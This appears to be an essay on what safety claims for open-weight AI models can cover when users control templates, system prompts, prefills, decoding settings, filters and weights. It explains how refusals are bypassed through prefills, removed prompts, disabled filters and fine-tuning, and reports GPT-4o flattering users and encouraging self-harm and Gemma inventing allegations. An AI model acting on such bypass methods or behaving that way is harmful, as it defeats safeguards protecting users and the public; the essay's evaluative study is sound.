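# Safety claims for open-weight models when users control every setting

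## What is released with the weights and what surrounds them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A hosted model is available only through a service, whose operator runs the model and sets its limits. Developers of both kinds make safety claims, for instance that a model declines to help with fraud or weapons. The operator of a hosted model can keep it under the conditions used to test the claim. People who download an open-weight model choose their own conditions, so it is unclear which conditions the developer's claim has to cover. That depends first on what the developer releases and what it keeps.

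Some companies offer the same model both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights, so the two can be compared easily. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, does this with its reasoning model R1. Suppose someone asks R1 for a letter that would trick a pensioner into giving up her bank details, first through DeepSeek's chat service and then using a copy on their own hardware. They would need a powerful server for the copy, since the full model is too large for a consumer laptop (Fortune, 2025).

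On DeepSeek's service, the company's software formats each request and controls how the answer is generated. The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a second layer that runs after each round. The service compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If something matches, it sends the whole exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven written safety standards, and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to retract the answer. Users of the app have seen behavior that fits this description. When asked about the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the app displayed paragraphs on human rights violations and then abruptly replaced them with a stock line.

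The keyword list and the second model do not come with the weights, so nothing removes R1's answers when it runs on the user's own machine. In DeepSeek's own tests, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe without this layer and 8.5% with it, so much of the hosted service's safety is missing from the download. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who builds a service on R1 set up a similar system. Fortune also found that local versions censored themselves far less consistently, but those were smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from R1. Fortune's comparison therefore changes both the model and the system around it, while DeepSeek's tests compare the same model with and without the layer.

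The operator of a hosted service can also log what people ask, close an account, or replace a model that turns out badly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and nobody can recall those copies. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared models to helpers in the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He said that companies control your dealings with some helpers, while others "you just get to take home and do whatever you want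 with".

### How a model writes an answer, and where the settings enter

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The *weights* are the numbers that training has adjusted, and this model has about 117 billion. Given any sequence of tokens, a calculation with the weights produces the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds. This is all the model does, even in a chat. *Chat templates*, a guide by Hugging Face, whose site distributes many open-weight models, describes as the "critical insight" that all chat models "continue a sequence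 of tokens".

A *chat template* turns a conversation into a single input sequence, using fixed text and special tokens to mark who is speaking. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a last one opens the assistant's turn, so that the most likely continuation is a reply. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message. Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models that different teams trained from the same base model. They use different markers, and each would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

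The *system prompt* is a block of instructions placed before the conversation, normally by whoever deploys the model. A bank might use it to tell the model to discuss only accounts and cards. In gpt-oss it also sets how long the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI trained these models to prioritize system messages over "developer" messages (from a firm that builds an application), and developer messages over user messages. This lets a company that serves the model set rules for application builders, and lets the builders set rules for their customers. These controls depend on different people writing the different messages. Someone running the model on a private machine writes all of them and can give a request any rank.

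A *prefill* is the beginning of a model's answer, written by someone else, which the model then continues. Programmers use prefills for routine purposes, such as getting an answer in a particular data format by writing the first few characters of that format themselves. This works because the model computes its continuation from the tokens alone, so text in the assistant's turn counts as the start of the answer, whoever wrote it.

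*Decoding settings* are the rules by which the software picks the next token from the model's probabilities. The best known is temperature. For a temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the most likely tokens, and a higher one evens out the probabilities. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Another common rule, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

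A model samples its refusals the same way it samples any other answer. If 95% of the probability for some request lies on openings that lead to a refusal, then at temperature 1 about one attempt in twenty will begin some other way, though that attempt may still end in a refusal or in something useless. "The model refuses this request" is therefore a claim about probabilities, and it is incomplete without the decoding settings and the number of attempts.

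*Tools* let a model do more than write. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search the web or run code. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browser, a programming environment and any other functions that a developer describes to it. The person who runs the software decides which tools are connected and what they can access.

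*Filters* are separate from the model's calculation. An input filter checks the request before the model gets it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user does. DeepSeek's keyword list and its second model together make up a filter. It may be very effective while it runs, but it does not change the weights.

Some hosted services let customers control several of these settings. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and also sells access to it. According to Moonshot AI's customer documentation, *Kimi K3*, customers can write their own system messages, define tools and supply a prefill. They cannot change the temperature or other sampling rules or switch off the model's reasoning, and they need a paid account with a cap on the rate of requests. Hosted customers therefore have partial control over some settings,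 especially the system prompt, and none over others, such as temperature, which anyone running the weights can change.

### What refusal training does

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict a vast body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further, largely on conversations, to be helpful and behave as the developer wants. This stage includes *refusal training*, in which the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse in this way, using conversations in the chat format released with the model. Such training makes refusals likely in contexts similar to those in training. Whether refusals carry over to other contexts has to be tested, and they may not always do so. The models tested in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) refused harmful requests less often when run with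 an incomplete chat template.

Refusal training also leaves the knowledge in place. A model that declines to explain how a poison works was usually trained on text about poisons and can still use that knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite several studies which found that knowledge is hard to remove or change once a model has absorbed it. OpenAI demonstrated this before releasing gpt-oss, when it trained a private copy to comply with unsafe requests and found the method highly effective. The only way to keep knowledge out of a model is to exclude it from the start, and OpenAI tried this for gpt-oss by removing some hazardous material, especially about biology, from the pretraining text. No setting can bring out knowledge that a model never learned, but how well such removal works in practice is disputed.

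### What the download contains

The file list for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* on Hugging Face is typical of a large release. The sizes below are from October 2025.

| Part | Size | What it does | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15 files, about 65 GB | Hold what the model learned | Run them, train them further or edit them |
| Network configuration | 2 kB | Describes the shape of the network | Keep it; the weights will not load properly without it |
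| Tokenizer | 28 MB | Turns text into tokens and back | Keep it; the weights fit only this vocabulary |
| Chat template | 17 kB | Lays out the conversation | Edit, replace or bypass it |
| Generation defaults | 177 bytes | Suggest decoding settings | Override them at every request |
| Licence and usage policy | 11 kB and 201 bytes | State legal terms | Obey or break them; they have no technical effect |
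| Model card | 7 kB | Describes the model and its recommended use | Read or ignore it |

The chat template and the generation defaults, which also shape what the model writes, would together fill a few printed pages, and anyone with a text editor can rewrite them. Hugging Face supports this and publishes a manual, *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*, for people who want to write their own templates. OpenAI changed both files after first uploading them, so two people who follow the defaults may run different versions, depending on when they downloaded the model.

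Licences limit what people may do with a model, but the limits tend to be commercial. The licence printed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* allows anyone to run, fine-tune or otherwise modify the model. Large firms that sell access to it need a separate agreement, very successful products must display its name, and users must comply with the law. No clause requires a particular template or system prompt. Firms with lawyers and a reputation to protect will take these terms seriously, but the terms are unlikely to deter someone who is already willing to commit fraud.

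Some developers also publish a companion filter. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* introduces a version of gpt-oss trained to classify text according to a written policy. The application builder writes the policy, puts it in the system prompt and submits the text to be checked as the user's message. The filter model returns a label, and the builder's own software has to act on it. The filter is a separate download, and gpt-oss-120b runs without it. It helps application builders who want protection, but it does not restrain people who hold the weights. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable to release but "trivial" for those users to disable.

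Here *w* stands for the weights and *c* for a configuration, meaning one complete choice of template, system prompt, prefill (or none), decoding settings, filters and tools. Every use or test of a model involves some pair (*w*, *c*). The default configuration, *c*₀, is the one the developer ships and recommends. For gpt-oss-120b, *c*₀ is OpenAI's template, default system prompt and generation defaults, with no prefill and no filter. DeepSeek's chat service runs R1's weights in a configuration other than *c*₀, because it includes a filter that DeepSeek recommends but does not ship. A user who changes settings moves from (*w*, *c*₀) to (*w*, *c*). A user who trains or edits the weights moves to (*w*′, *c*), where *w*′ is a different set of numbers and, for the purposes of a safety claim, possibly a different model.

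## What a safety claim covers

A developer who reports that its model helps with 2% of harmful requests has measured one pair (*w*, *c*) of weights and configuration on one set of requests. The number becomes a safety claim when the developer adds a limit and a range, for example that the model helps with less than 5% of these requests in these configurations with these weights. If the developer doesn't state the range, readers will assume one, probably wider than anything the developer tested.

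Security researchers try to state in advance the conditions a claim covers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which deals with attackers who try to fool image classifiers, spam filters and similar systems, argues that every defence should come with a statement of what the attacker can do and what protection the defence gives under those conditions. Without such a statement, it argues, either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any experiment would.

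In fairness to developers, an attack outside the conditions stated in a safety claim does not break the defence, though it may be useful research. If a company promised refusals only under its own chat template, someone who gets harmful answers under a new template has not refuted that claim. The critic has to argue instead that the promise was too narrow to be worth much, which requires a way to describe how narrow it was.

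### The harmful-compliance rate

Let *h*(*r*, *w*, *c*) be the probability that the weights *w*, run in configuration *c*, give substantive help with request *r*. For a set of *n* harmful requests, the *harmful-compliance rate* is the average:

*H*(*w*, *c*) = (1/*n*) × the sum of *h*(*r*, *w*, *c*) over all *n* requests

The rate at which a model complies with harmful requests depends heavily on which requests are in the test set. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, tested five open-weight models on seven kinds of ethically fraught request. Mistral Nemo provided surveillance designs every time and helped with trafficking 26.7% of the time. A test set with nine trafficking requests for every surveillance request would therefore give this model a rate of about 34%, and the reverse mixture would give about 93%. Both figures would be correct, but they don't mean much unless we know the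 mixture.

A safety claim also depends on what counts as substantive help. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, counted an answer only if two separate classifier models both rated it as strong, usable assistance. A laxer standard would have produced higher rates of substantive help from the same answers.

### Four claims of increasing width

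Let *L* be a fixed limit and *u* a way of wording the requests, with *u*₀ as the plain wording in the test set. *H*(*w*, *c*, *u*) is the rate when the requests use wording *u*. A developer could then make any of four claims.

| Claim | Formula | What the user may change |
|---|---|---|
| Default claim | *H*(*w*, *c*₀, *u*₀) ≤ *L* | Nothing |
| Wording claim | max over *u* of *H*(*w*, *c*₀, *u*) ≤ *L* | The wording |
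| Configuration claim | max over *u* and *c* of *H*(*w*, *c*, *u*) ≤ *L* | The wording and every setting |
| Weight-change claim | max over *u*, *c* and *w*′ of *H*(*w*′, *c*, *u*) ≤ *L*, for every *w*′ within reach of *w* on a budget *B* | The wording, every setting and, up to the budget, the weights |

Each row allows everything the row above it allows, because the plain wording is one of the possible wordings, *c*₀ is one of the configurations, and any budget permits leaving the weights unchanged. The maximum over a set can't be smaller than the maximum over part of it, so the left side of the inequality can only stay the same or rise as we go down the table.

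Measured figures follow this order only if the tester carries earlier results forward. A laboratory that tries 500 wordings under the default template, and then a handful of configurations with the plain wording, may well get a lower number from the second test because it searched less. A published maximum covers only what the testers tried, so it is a lower bound on the true maximum.

A failure under the default configuration refutes all four claims, while a pass establishes only the default claim, and only for the requests tested. A pass is weak evidence for the wider claims because it rules out only one of the many ways they could be false, and sampling a few of the others at random doesn't help much. Carlini and colleagues calculate, for a comparable case, that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A user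 who is looking for a failure doesn't sample at random, and so may find one that random testing misses.

For example, by DeepSeek's own figures, a claim that fewer than 10% of R1's answers are unsafe would be true of the hosted service, which has a filter, but false of the downloadable model. Testing the hosted service more thoroughly would not make the claim true of the download.

Researchers often have good reasons to test only one configuration. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in Bengali, runs 18 models at temperature 0 with no system prompt. It cites earlier work in which decoding settings alone moved the safety rates of open models from near zero to over 95%, and it fixes the settings so that this variation does not obscure differences between models. But the configuration claim is about that variation, so the benchmark's results cannot support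 that claim. They also don't fully support the default claim for any model whose developer recommends a system prompt or a different temperature.

### Why the last claim needs a budget

Without a budget, the weight-change claim is false for every model, because the new weights *w*′ could be any numbers that fit the network, including those of a model trained from scratch to be dangerous. Casper and colleagues make the related practical point that enough *fine-tuning* (further training on chosen examples) can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make this laborious.

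Researchers have not agreed on how to measure an attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues list training steps, tokens, computing power and effort among the measures in use, and the same budget can look large or small depending on the measure. They point out that an attack using thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that withstands one may be less robust than it sounds.

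In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI assessed gpt-oss before its release. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Because they state the budget, readers can challenge it. They call it a "key flaw" that earlier safety tests on open-weight models studied only the released version.

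A safety claim that covers changes to a model's weights is the hardest to defend. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defending against fine-tuning as strictly harder than defending against cleverly altered inputs. One reason is that anyone who can change the weights can also change the inputs.

### Two ways to take the worst case

"The maximum over all configurations" is ambiguous. It could mean that the user must use one configuration for every request, or that the user can choose a different one for each request. The two readings can give very different numbers.

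Take ten harmful requests and a model that answers none of them by default. Someone tries three other configurations, with these results:

| Configuration | Requests that get substantive help | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 0 in 10 |
| A | 1, 2 | 2 in 10 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 3 in 10 |
| C | 5, 6 | 2 in 10 |
| Best single configuration (B) | 3, 4, 5 | 3 in 10 |
| Best configuration for each request | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 in 10 |

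The *single-configuration worst case* is 3 in 10, because no configuration does better than B. The *per-request worst case* is 6 in 10, because a user who can switch gets help with six different requests. Request 5 counts once, although B and C both get it answered. Nothing unlocked requests 7 to 10, but a fourth configuration might. In symbols:

Single-configuration worst case = max over *c* of [(1/*n*) × the sum over *r* of *h*(*r*, *w*, *c*)]

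Per-request worst case = (1/*n*) × the sum over *r* of [max over *c* of *h*(*r*, *w*, *c*)]

The per-request figure is always at least as large as the single-configuration figure. The two are equal when one configuration does at least as well as every other on every request. The configuration claim in the earlier table uses the single-configuration form, and a developer who wanted to promise more could state the claim per request.

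The distinction comes from older work. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, complained that papers on fooling image classifiers reported the error rate of the strongest single attack. If 100 attacks each fool the classifier on only one of 100 images, and each on a different image, the strongest attack has an error rate of 1%, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image always succeeds. Researchers who study how to choose among algorithms have long made the same distinction. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for that field, calls the best single algorithm the "single best solver" and the best choice for each problem the "virtual best solver".

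The per-request measure is mostly the one that suits open-weight models, since a person with a private copy can try a request in many ways and keep the best result. Goodfellow notes that a service may ban accounts that seem to be experimenting, but no one can ban a user from a model on their own computer. However, I would not treat the per-request figure as what every user gets.

A user can keep the best answer only if they recognise it, and someone who knows no chemistry may be unable to pick the right one out of several confident answers. That person is more likely to copy a configuration someone else has published, and the single-configuration figure describes this case better.

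Repetition complicates both measures. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of answer opening in five versions each, or 115 attempts per request, and reported both worst cases. But if a plain request has a 5% chance of getting help on each attempt, at least one of 115 independent attempts will succeed 99.7% of the time, even with no change of settings. So the researchers also sent each plain request to the model 115 times. The difference between the two results shows how much changing the opening adds to the effect of repetition alone.

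### Declining to help and being unable to help

*H* can be low because the model declines to help or because it cannot give useful help. A *refusal claim* is a safety claim about what the model declines to do, and a *capability claim* is one about what it cannot do, however it is used.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, compares these arguments to reasons a diamond might be safe from a robber. The robber may be an infant, may be in jail, or may be someone who does not steal. Only the first reason corresponds to a capability claim, which has to hold even if the developer releases the weights and removes every restriction. A hosted service's filters and account bans correspond to the jail, and they no longer apply when users run the released weights themselves. Refusal training corresponds to trying to make the robber someone who does not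 steal.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's compliance with dangerous requests separately from its related knowledge. It then multiplies the compliance rate by the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. To keep refusals from hiding knowledge, the test counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, out of four, as its answer, even if the model would have declined to answer.

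Suppose that two models each comply 2% of the time, and that one scores 80% on the test and the other 30%. Multiplying compliance by score gives 1.6% and 0.6%, so both models look harmless. If someone removes the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the products become 76% and 28.5%. The second figure overstates the weaker model's knowledge, because random guessing among four options scores 25%. The product is useful for comparing models, but it does not fall to zero for a model that knows nothing.

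People confuse claims about what a model cannot do with claims about what it will refuse to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives one of each as examples of a single type of argument. The first is that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it, and the second is that its training makes it refuse across the tested scenarios. The second gives no support to the first. The same confusion can affect how people read test scores. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one test of biological knowledge because it refused to answer, but a version that Wallace and colleagues had trained further beat the human experts on it, so reading the zero as ignorance would have been badly wrong.

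### Three awkward models

The first case is a model that refuses only when its system prompt is present. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made such a model by using a system prompt to tell Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, not to answer mathematics questions. It refused 99.6% of a set of school problems, but its weights were unchanged, so it was still as capable of arithmetic as before. If a developer shipped that prompt as part of *c*₀, the default claim would be true, but the configuration claim would fail as soon as someone deleted the prompt.

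*MinorBench* (2025) tested six models on requests that are unsuitable for children. Without child-safety instructions, most refused fewer than 10% of the requests. Explicit instructions greatly raised the refusal rates of nearly all the models. A school can reasonably rely on such a model with the instructions in place, but it is relying partly on its own prompt.

A model that refuses in every configuration but gives wrong answers when someone forces it to respond is harder to classify. The configuration claim holds, because forcing a response must involve something beyond the settings, such as a change to the weights. A capability claim holds too, but only if every method of forcing a response within the budget produces wrong answers.

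Nikolić and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless topics with known right answers, applied eight methods of getting past the refusals, and measured how much accuracy was lost:

Loss = (original accuracy − accuracy when forced) / original accuracy

One jailbreak method reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others barely affected it. The knowledge was still in the weights, and the method caused the poor answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that this loss shrinks as models improve. Across 28 methods, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, and its much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Both are hosted models. In a preliminary experiment on longer, multi-step tasks, the loss was 40%, so it may continue to limit misuse for longer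 on complicated work. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on it.

The last model complies in every setting but contains no harmful knowledge. If the grader counts any compliance as a failure, the model fails even the default claim. If the grader counts only substantive help, it may pass all four claims, although it would rank last on a refusal test. The second method seems right for serious harms, since a useless answer about nerve agents doesn't help anyone make them.

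A claim that a model cannot help with a dangerous task because it lacks the knowledge has to cover the documents and tools a user can add. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when given a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. With a search tool, the model might find such a text itself. Its lack of knowledge may still limit how much it can help, since human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

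## The argument that a claim must hold under every setting the user controls

A developer can check the default claim with one round of tests. The configuration claim takes far more work and is more likely to turn out false, so anyone who asks developers to meet it owes them a reason. The reason is an argument with four premises:

1. How often a model refuses depends on its configuration.
2. Whoever runs the weights chooses the configuration.
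3. After release, the developer cannot see how people use the weights, limit that use or take the weights back.
4. Readers take a safety claim about released weights to be a claim about what users can get from them.

Therefore a safety claim about released weights must hold over every configuration that a user can choose.

The conclusion restricts only what developers may claim. A developer who makes no safety claim can release a model that helps with everything and still comply.

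The argument depends on all four premises. If settings made no difference to refusals, a test of the default configuration would cover the others. If the developer kept control of the settings, users could not reach the configurations in which the model fails. If the developer could recall a faulty model, a false claim might matter for only a few days. If every reader understood the claim as a statement about default settings, it would not mislead anyone.

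### Refusals depend on the configuration

DeepSeek's tests of R1 with and without the company's filter support this premise. Changes to the template, the system prompt and the decoding settings have also altered refusal rates in other models.

Still, some models resist some changes. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks (wordings devised to get past refusals) into harmful requests. Between 97.9% and 99.3% of the answers were safe, depending on the kind of request, which is about the same as for OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini. These are good results, but they bear only on the claim about wording, because the testers didn't change the settings.

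A model that keeps refusing under twenty different system prompts might still comply when a user prefills the start of its response. Tests of some settings therefore don't establish a claim about all of them.

The objection does show that nobody can settle the premise for every model at once. If some model refuses equally often in every configuration, its developer could test a wide range of settings and publish the configuration claim with no further work. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that refusals may depend on the configuration and that a developer cannot assume otherwise without testing.

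### Whoever runs the weights chooses the configuration

People mainly use open-weight models through the developer's own service, through another company that hosts the model, or by running a copy on their own machine. The table shows who decides what in each case. The last two rows are not settings, but they affect what the developer can do after release.

| | Developer's own service | Third-party host | User's own machine |
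|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Developer | Host | User |
| System prompt | Developer, or the customer where the service allows it | Host, which may let application builders add instructions | User |
| Prefill | Developer decides whether to accept one | Host decides whether to accept one | User |
| Decoding settings | Developer, who may let customers change some | Host, which may let customers change some | User |
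| Filters | Developer | Host, if it runs any | User, if they want any |
| Tools | Developer, plus any that customers define | Host, plus any that application builders define | User |
| Version of the weights | Developer | Host | User |
| Record of requests | Developer | Host | User |

Running a copy at home is not always practical, as the size of R1 shows, but it is getting easier. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 GB.

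Many people use open-weight models through a host and never change the template or temperature. Whoever runs the weights still chooses the settings, because the host does both. But these cases cast doubt on treating whoever runs the weights as the user. If most users can't change the settings, it is unclear why a claim should cover settings they never see.

One answer is that a host's settings don't bind its customers completely. OpenAI tested how reliably gpt-oss puts a host's system message first, as it was trained to do. In one test, the system message told the model to withhold a phrase unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to get the phrase anyway. gpt-oss-120b passed 78.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%, against 91.7% for o4-mini. When protecting a password instead, gpt-oss-120b passed 96.5% of the time. These tests involved no harmful requests, but OpenAI concluded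 that application builders may be less able to prevent jailbreaks with a system message in gpt-oss than OpenAI is in o4-mini. It added that builders can train the model further to make up for this.

More importantly, people can choose their host. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 machines in 130 countries that ran open-weight models and accepted connections from the public internet. All of the machines, counted over 293 days, were outside the guardrails and monitoring that commercial platforms supply by default. Nearly half could call tools, for example to run code. About 23,000 machines accounted for most of the activity.

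Some operators also weaken the model's refusals on purpose. TechInformed reported that the researchers found at least 201 machines with ready-made system prompts that remove or weaken the model's safety instructions. That is about 0.1% of the total, but it may understate the true share because the researchers could read the prompts of only some machines. A permissive prompt also does not prove that anyone used the machine to cause harm.

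A strict host limits the configurations its customers can choose, so it can truthfully claim that it helps them with very few harmful requests. The developer of the weights can't make the same claim, because it doesn't control where people run the model. A person whose request is refused can use another host or download the weights. On a private machine, they can choose practically every configuration that any host offers and many that no host would.

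The same rule applies to hosted models, but their users control fewer settings. A safety claim about Moonshot AI's service for Kimi K3 should hold for any system message and any prefill, but it doesn't have to cover temperature changes, which customers can't make. A claim about the downloaded weights has to cover temperature changes too.

### After release, the developer cannot see, limit or revoke use

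When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in 2025, it used all three of the powers that a developer gives up by releasing weights: monitoring use, changing the system prompt and restoring an earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out the update from Thursday, 24 April, to Friday. Staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

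OpenAI needed to see the model in use to notice its flattery, because its tests before launch had mostly looked good, as had a small trial with real users. None of those tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. If the weights had been downloadable, OpenAI would have had the same gap in its tests and far less chance of noticing it, because the conversations would have taken place on other people's computers.

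In 2024, Microsoft researchers released the open-weight model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft acted faster than OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it couldn't remove the copies. A developer can publish a corrected version, but as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, it can't guarantee that anyone will switch to it.

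Developers keep some influence. They can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, and the sites that distribute models can remove them.

The licences are the weaker of these tools, partly because many models don't have a licence that restricts how people may use them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face had a licence with such restrictions, while 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. Well-known model families from Mistral, Alibaba, IBM and Microsoft don't have these restrictions.

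Licence restrictions often disappear when a model is built into a product. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's licence dropped the restrictive clauses in favour of more permissive terms.

Enforcement is even harder. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid military use. When Reuters asked about work by researchers at a Chinese military institute, a Meta director replied that any use by China's army was unauthorized. According to the Reuters report, carried by Daily Maverick (2024), Meta has limited ways to enforce its terms because the models are public.

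Download sites have more practical power. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and how its staff cited the licence of an underlying project. Bengio and colleagues consider such removals a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends that developers stop downloads of a harmful model to slow its spread, and offer a safer replacement so that people abandon the old one sooner. The institute also suggests releasing a model in stages so that the developer can watch how people use it before the weights become public.

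These measures can reduce the harm a model does, so the premise should be that after release, a developer can slow the spread of the weights but can't reliably observe, restrict or end their use. The measures do much less to make a safety claim true. If the released weights help with fraud under some system prompt, removing them from Hugging Face makes copies rarer, but each remaining copy still helps with fraud under that prompt.

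### Readers take the claim to be about what users can get

The last premise is about readers rather than models, and the support for it is indirect. The best evidence is that OpenAI tests its own models as if the premise were true. In comments to the US government, repeated in the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI argued that testing should ideally "reflect the range of ways that downstream actors can modify the model".

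OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) applies this reasoning to a use the company advises against. OpenAI recommends its safeguard models for labelling content, not for chat, but it ran safety tests in chat settings because anyone with the weights can use the models that way.

The evidence is limited, though, because what readers assume depends partly on what the developer tells them. Elsewhere in the gpt-oss card, OpenAI states that its results describe default performance unless it notes otherwise, and it puts its refusal tests under a heading that begins "Default Safety Performance". A careful reader would not take those refusal scores as a promise about every configuration.

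How readers interpret a safety claim depends partly on what they want to know. An official worried about fraud wants to know what a fraudster can get out of the model. A school choosing a homework assistant wants to know what its pupils will see under the settings the school will use. The two might read "the model declines harmful requests" as covering different configurations.

Developers can object that they meant a safety claim only for intended use. Google made a similar argument in 2025, after its open-weight model Gemma made up criminal allegations about US senator Marsha Blackburn. Android Authority (2025) reported that Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, and said it had not meant the model for factual questions from consumers.

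Senator Marsha Blackburn rejected this defence in a letter to Google, extracts of which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025). She argued that developers had already built Gemma into hundreds of applications, which the withdrawal didn't affect. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's flagship hosted model, didn't invent allegations when asked the same question. She concluded that Google had knowingly released Gemma without safeguards that it knew how to build.

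She is a party to the dispute, and her comparison with Gemini proves less than she suggests. Gemini is a different model inside a different system, so its better answer doesn't show that Google could have put the same protection into Gemma's weights. Her point about applications is stronger. Someone who uses an application built on Gemma may not know which model it runs on or which uses Google intended. If licence terms get lost between the model and the product, a statement about intended use can get lost too.

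A developer can still legitimately limit a safety claim to intended use, because application builders need tests of how a model behaves when they follow the developer's advice. But the developer should state the limit next to the result, where builders will see it before they rely on the number, rather than explain it after something has gone wrong.

### Claims about misuse and claims about intended use

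Limiting the claim to intended use doesn't work for misuse. Fraud is not an intended use of any model, so a claim that a model won't help fraudsters "in intended use" can only mean that it won't help those who leave the settings alone. That may be true and useful to know, since Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and some of those users presumably have bad intentions. But the claim doesn't cover fraudsters who change the settings themselves or copy a configuration from someone who did.

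The conclusion therefore holds for claims about misuse, while a claim about intended use has to cover only the configurations that it names. More generally, a claim should hold over whatever is under the control of the people it is about. Here is how that works for some claims that a developer might publish:

| Claim | What it has to cover |
|---|---|
| "The model does not help people commit fraud." | Every wording and every configuration |
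| "With our recommended settings, the model helps with fewer than 2% of these fraud requests." | The recommended settings and the requests in the test |
| "A homework assistant that uses our system prompt and filter rarely shows children unsuitable material." | That prompt and filter, and anything a child might type |
| "Nobody can get useful help with nerve agents from this model on a budget of $100,000." | Every wording and configuration, and any change to the weights within the budget |

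The claim about the recommended settings is respectable, provided that nobody shortens it to "the model refuses fraud requests" in a press release. The claim about the homework assistant is harder to support than it may look. Children can't remove the filter or edit the system prompt, but they can type whatever they like, and some will try hard to get a rude answer, so a test that used only polite questions would not support the claim.

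## How far refusals depend on the settings

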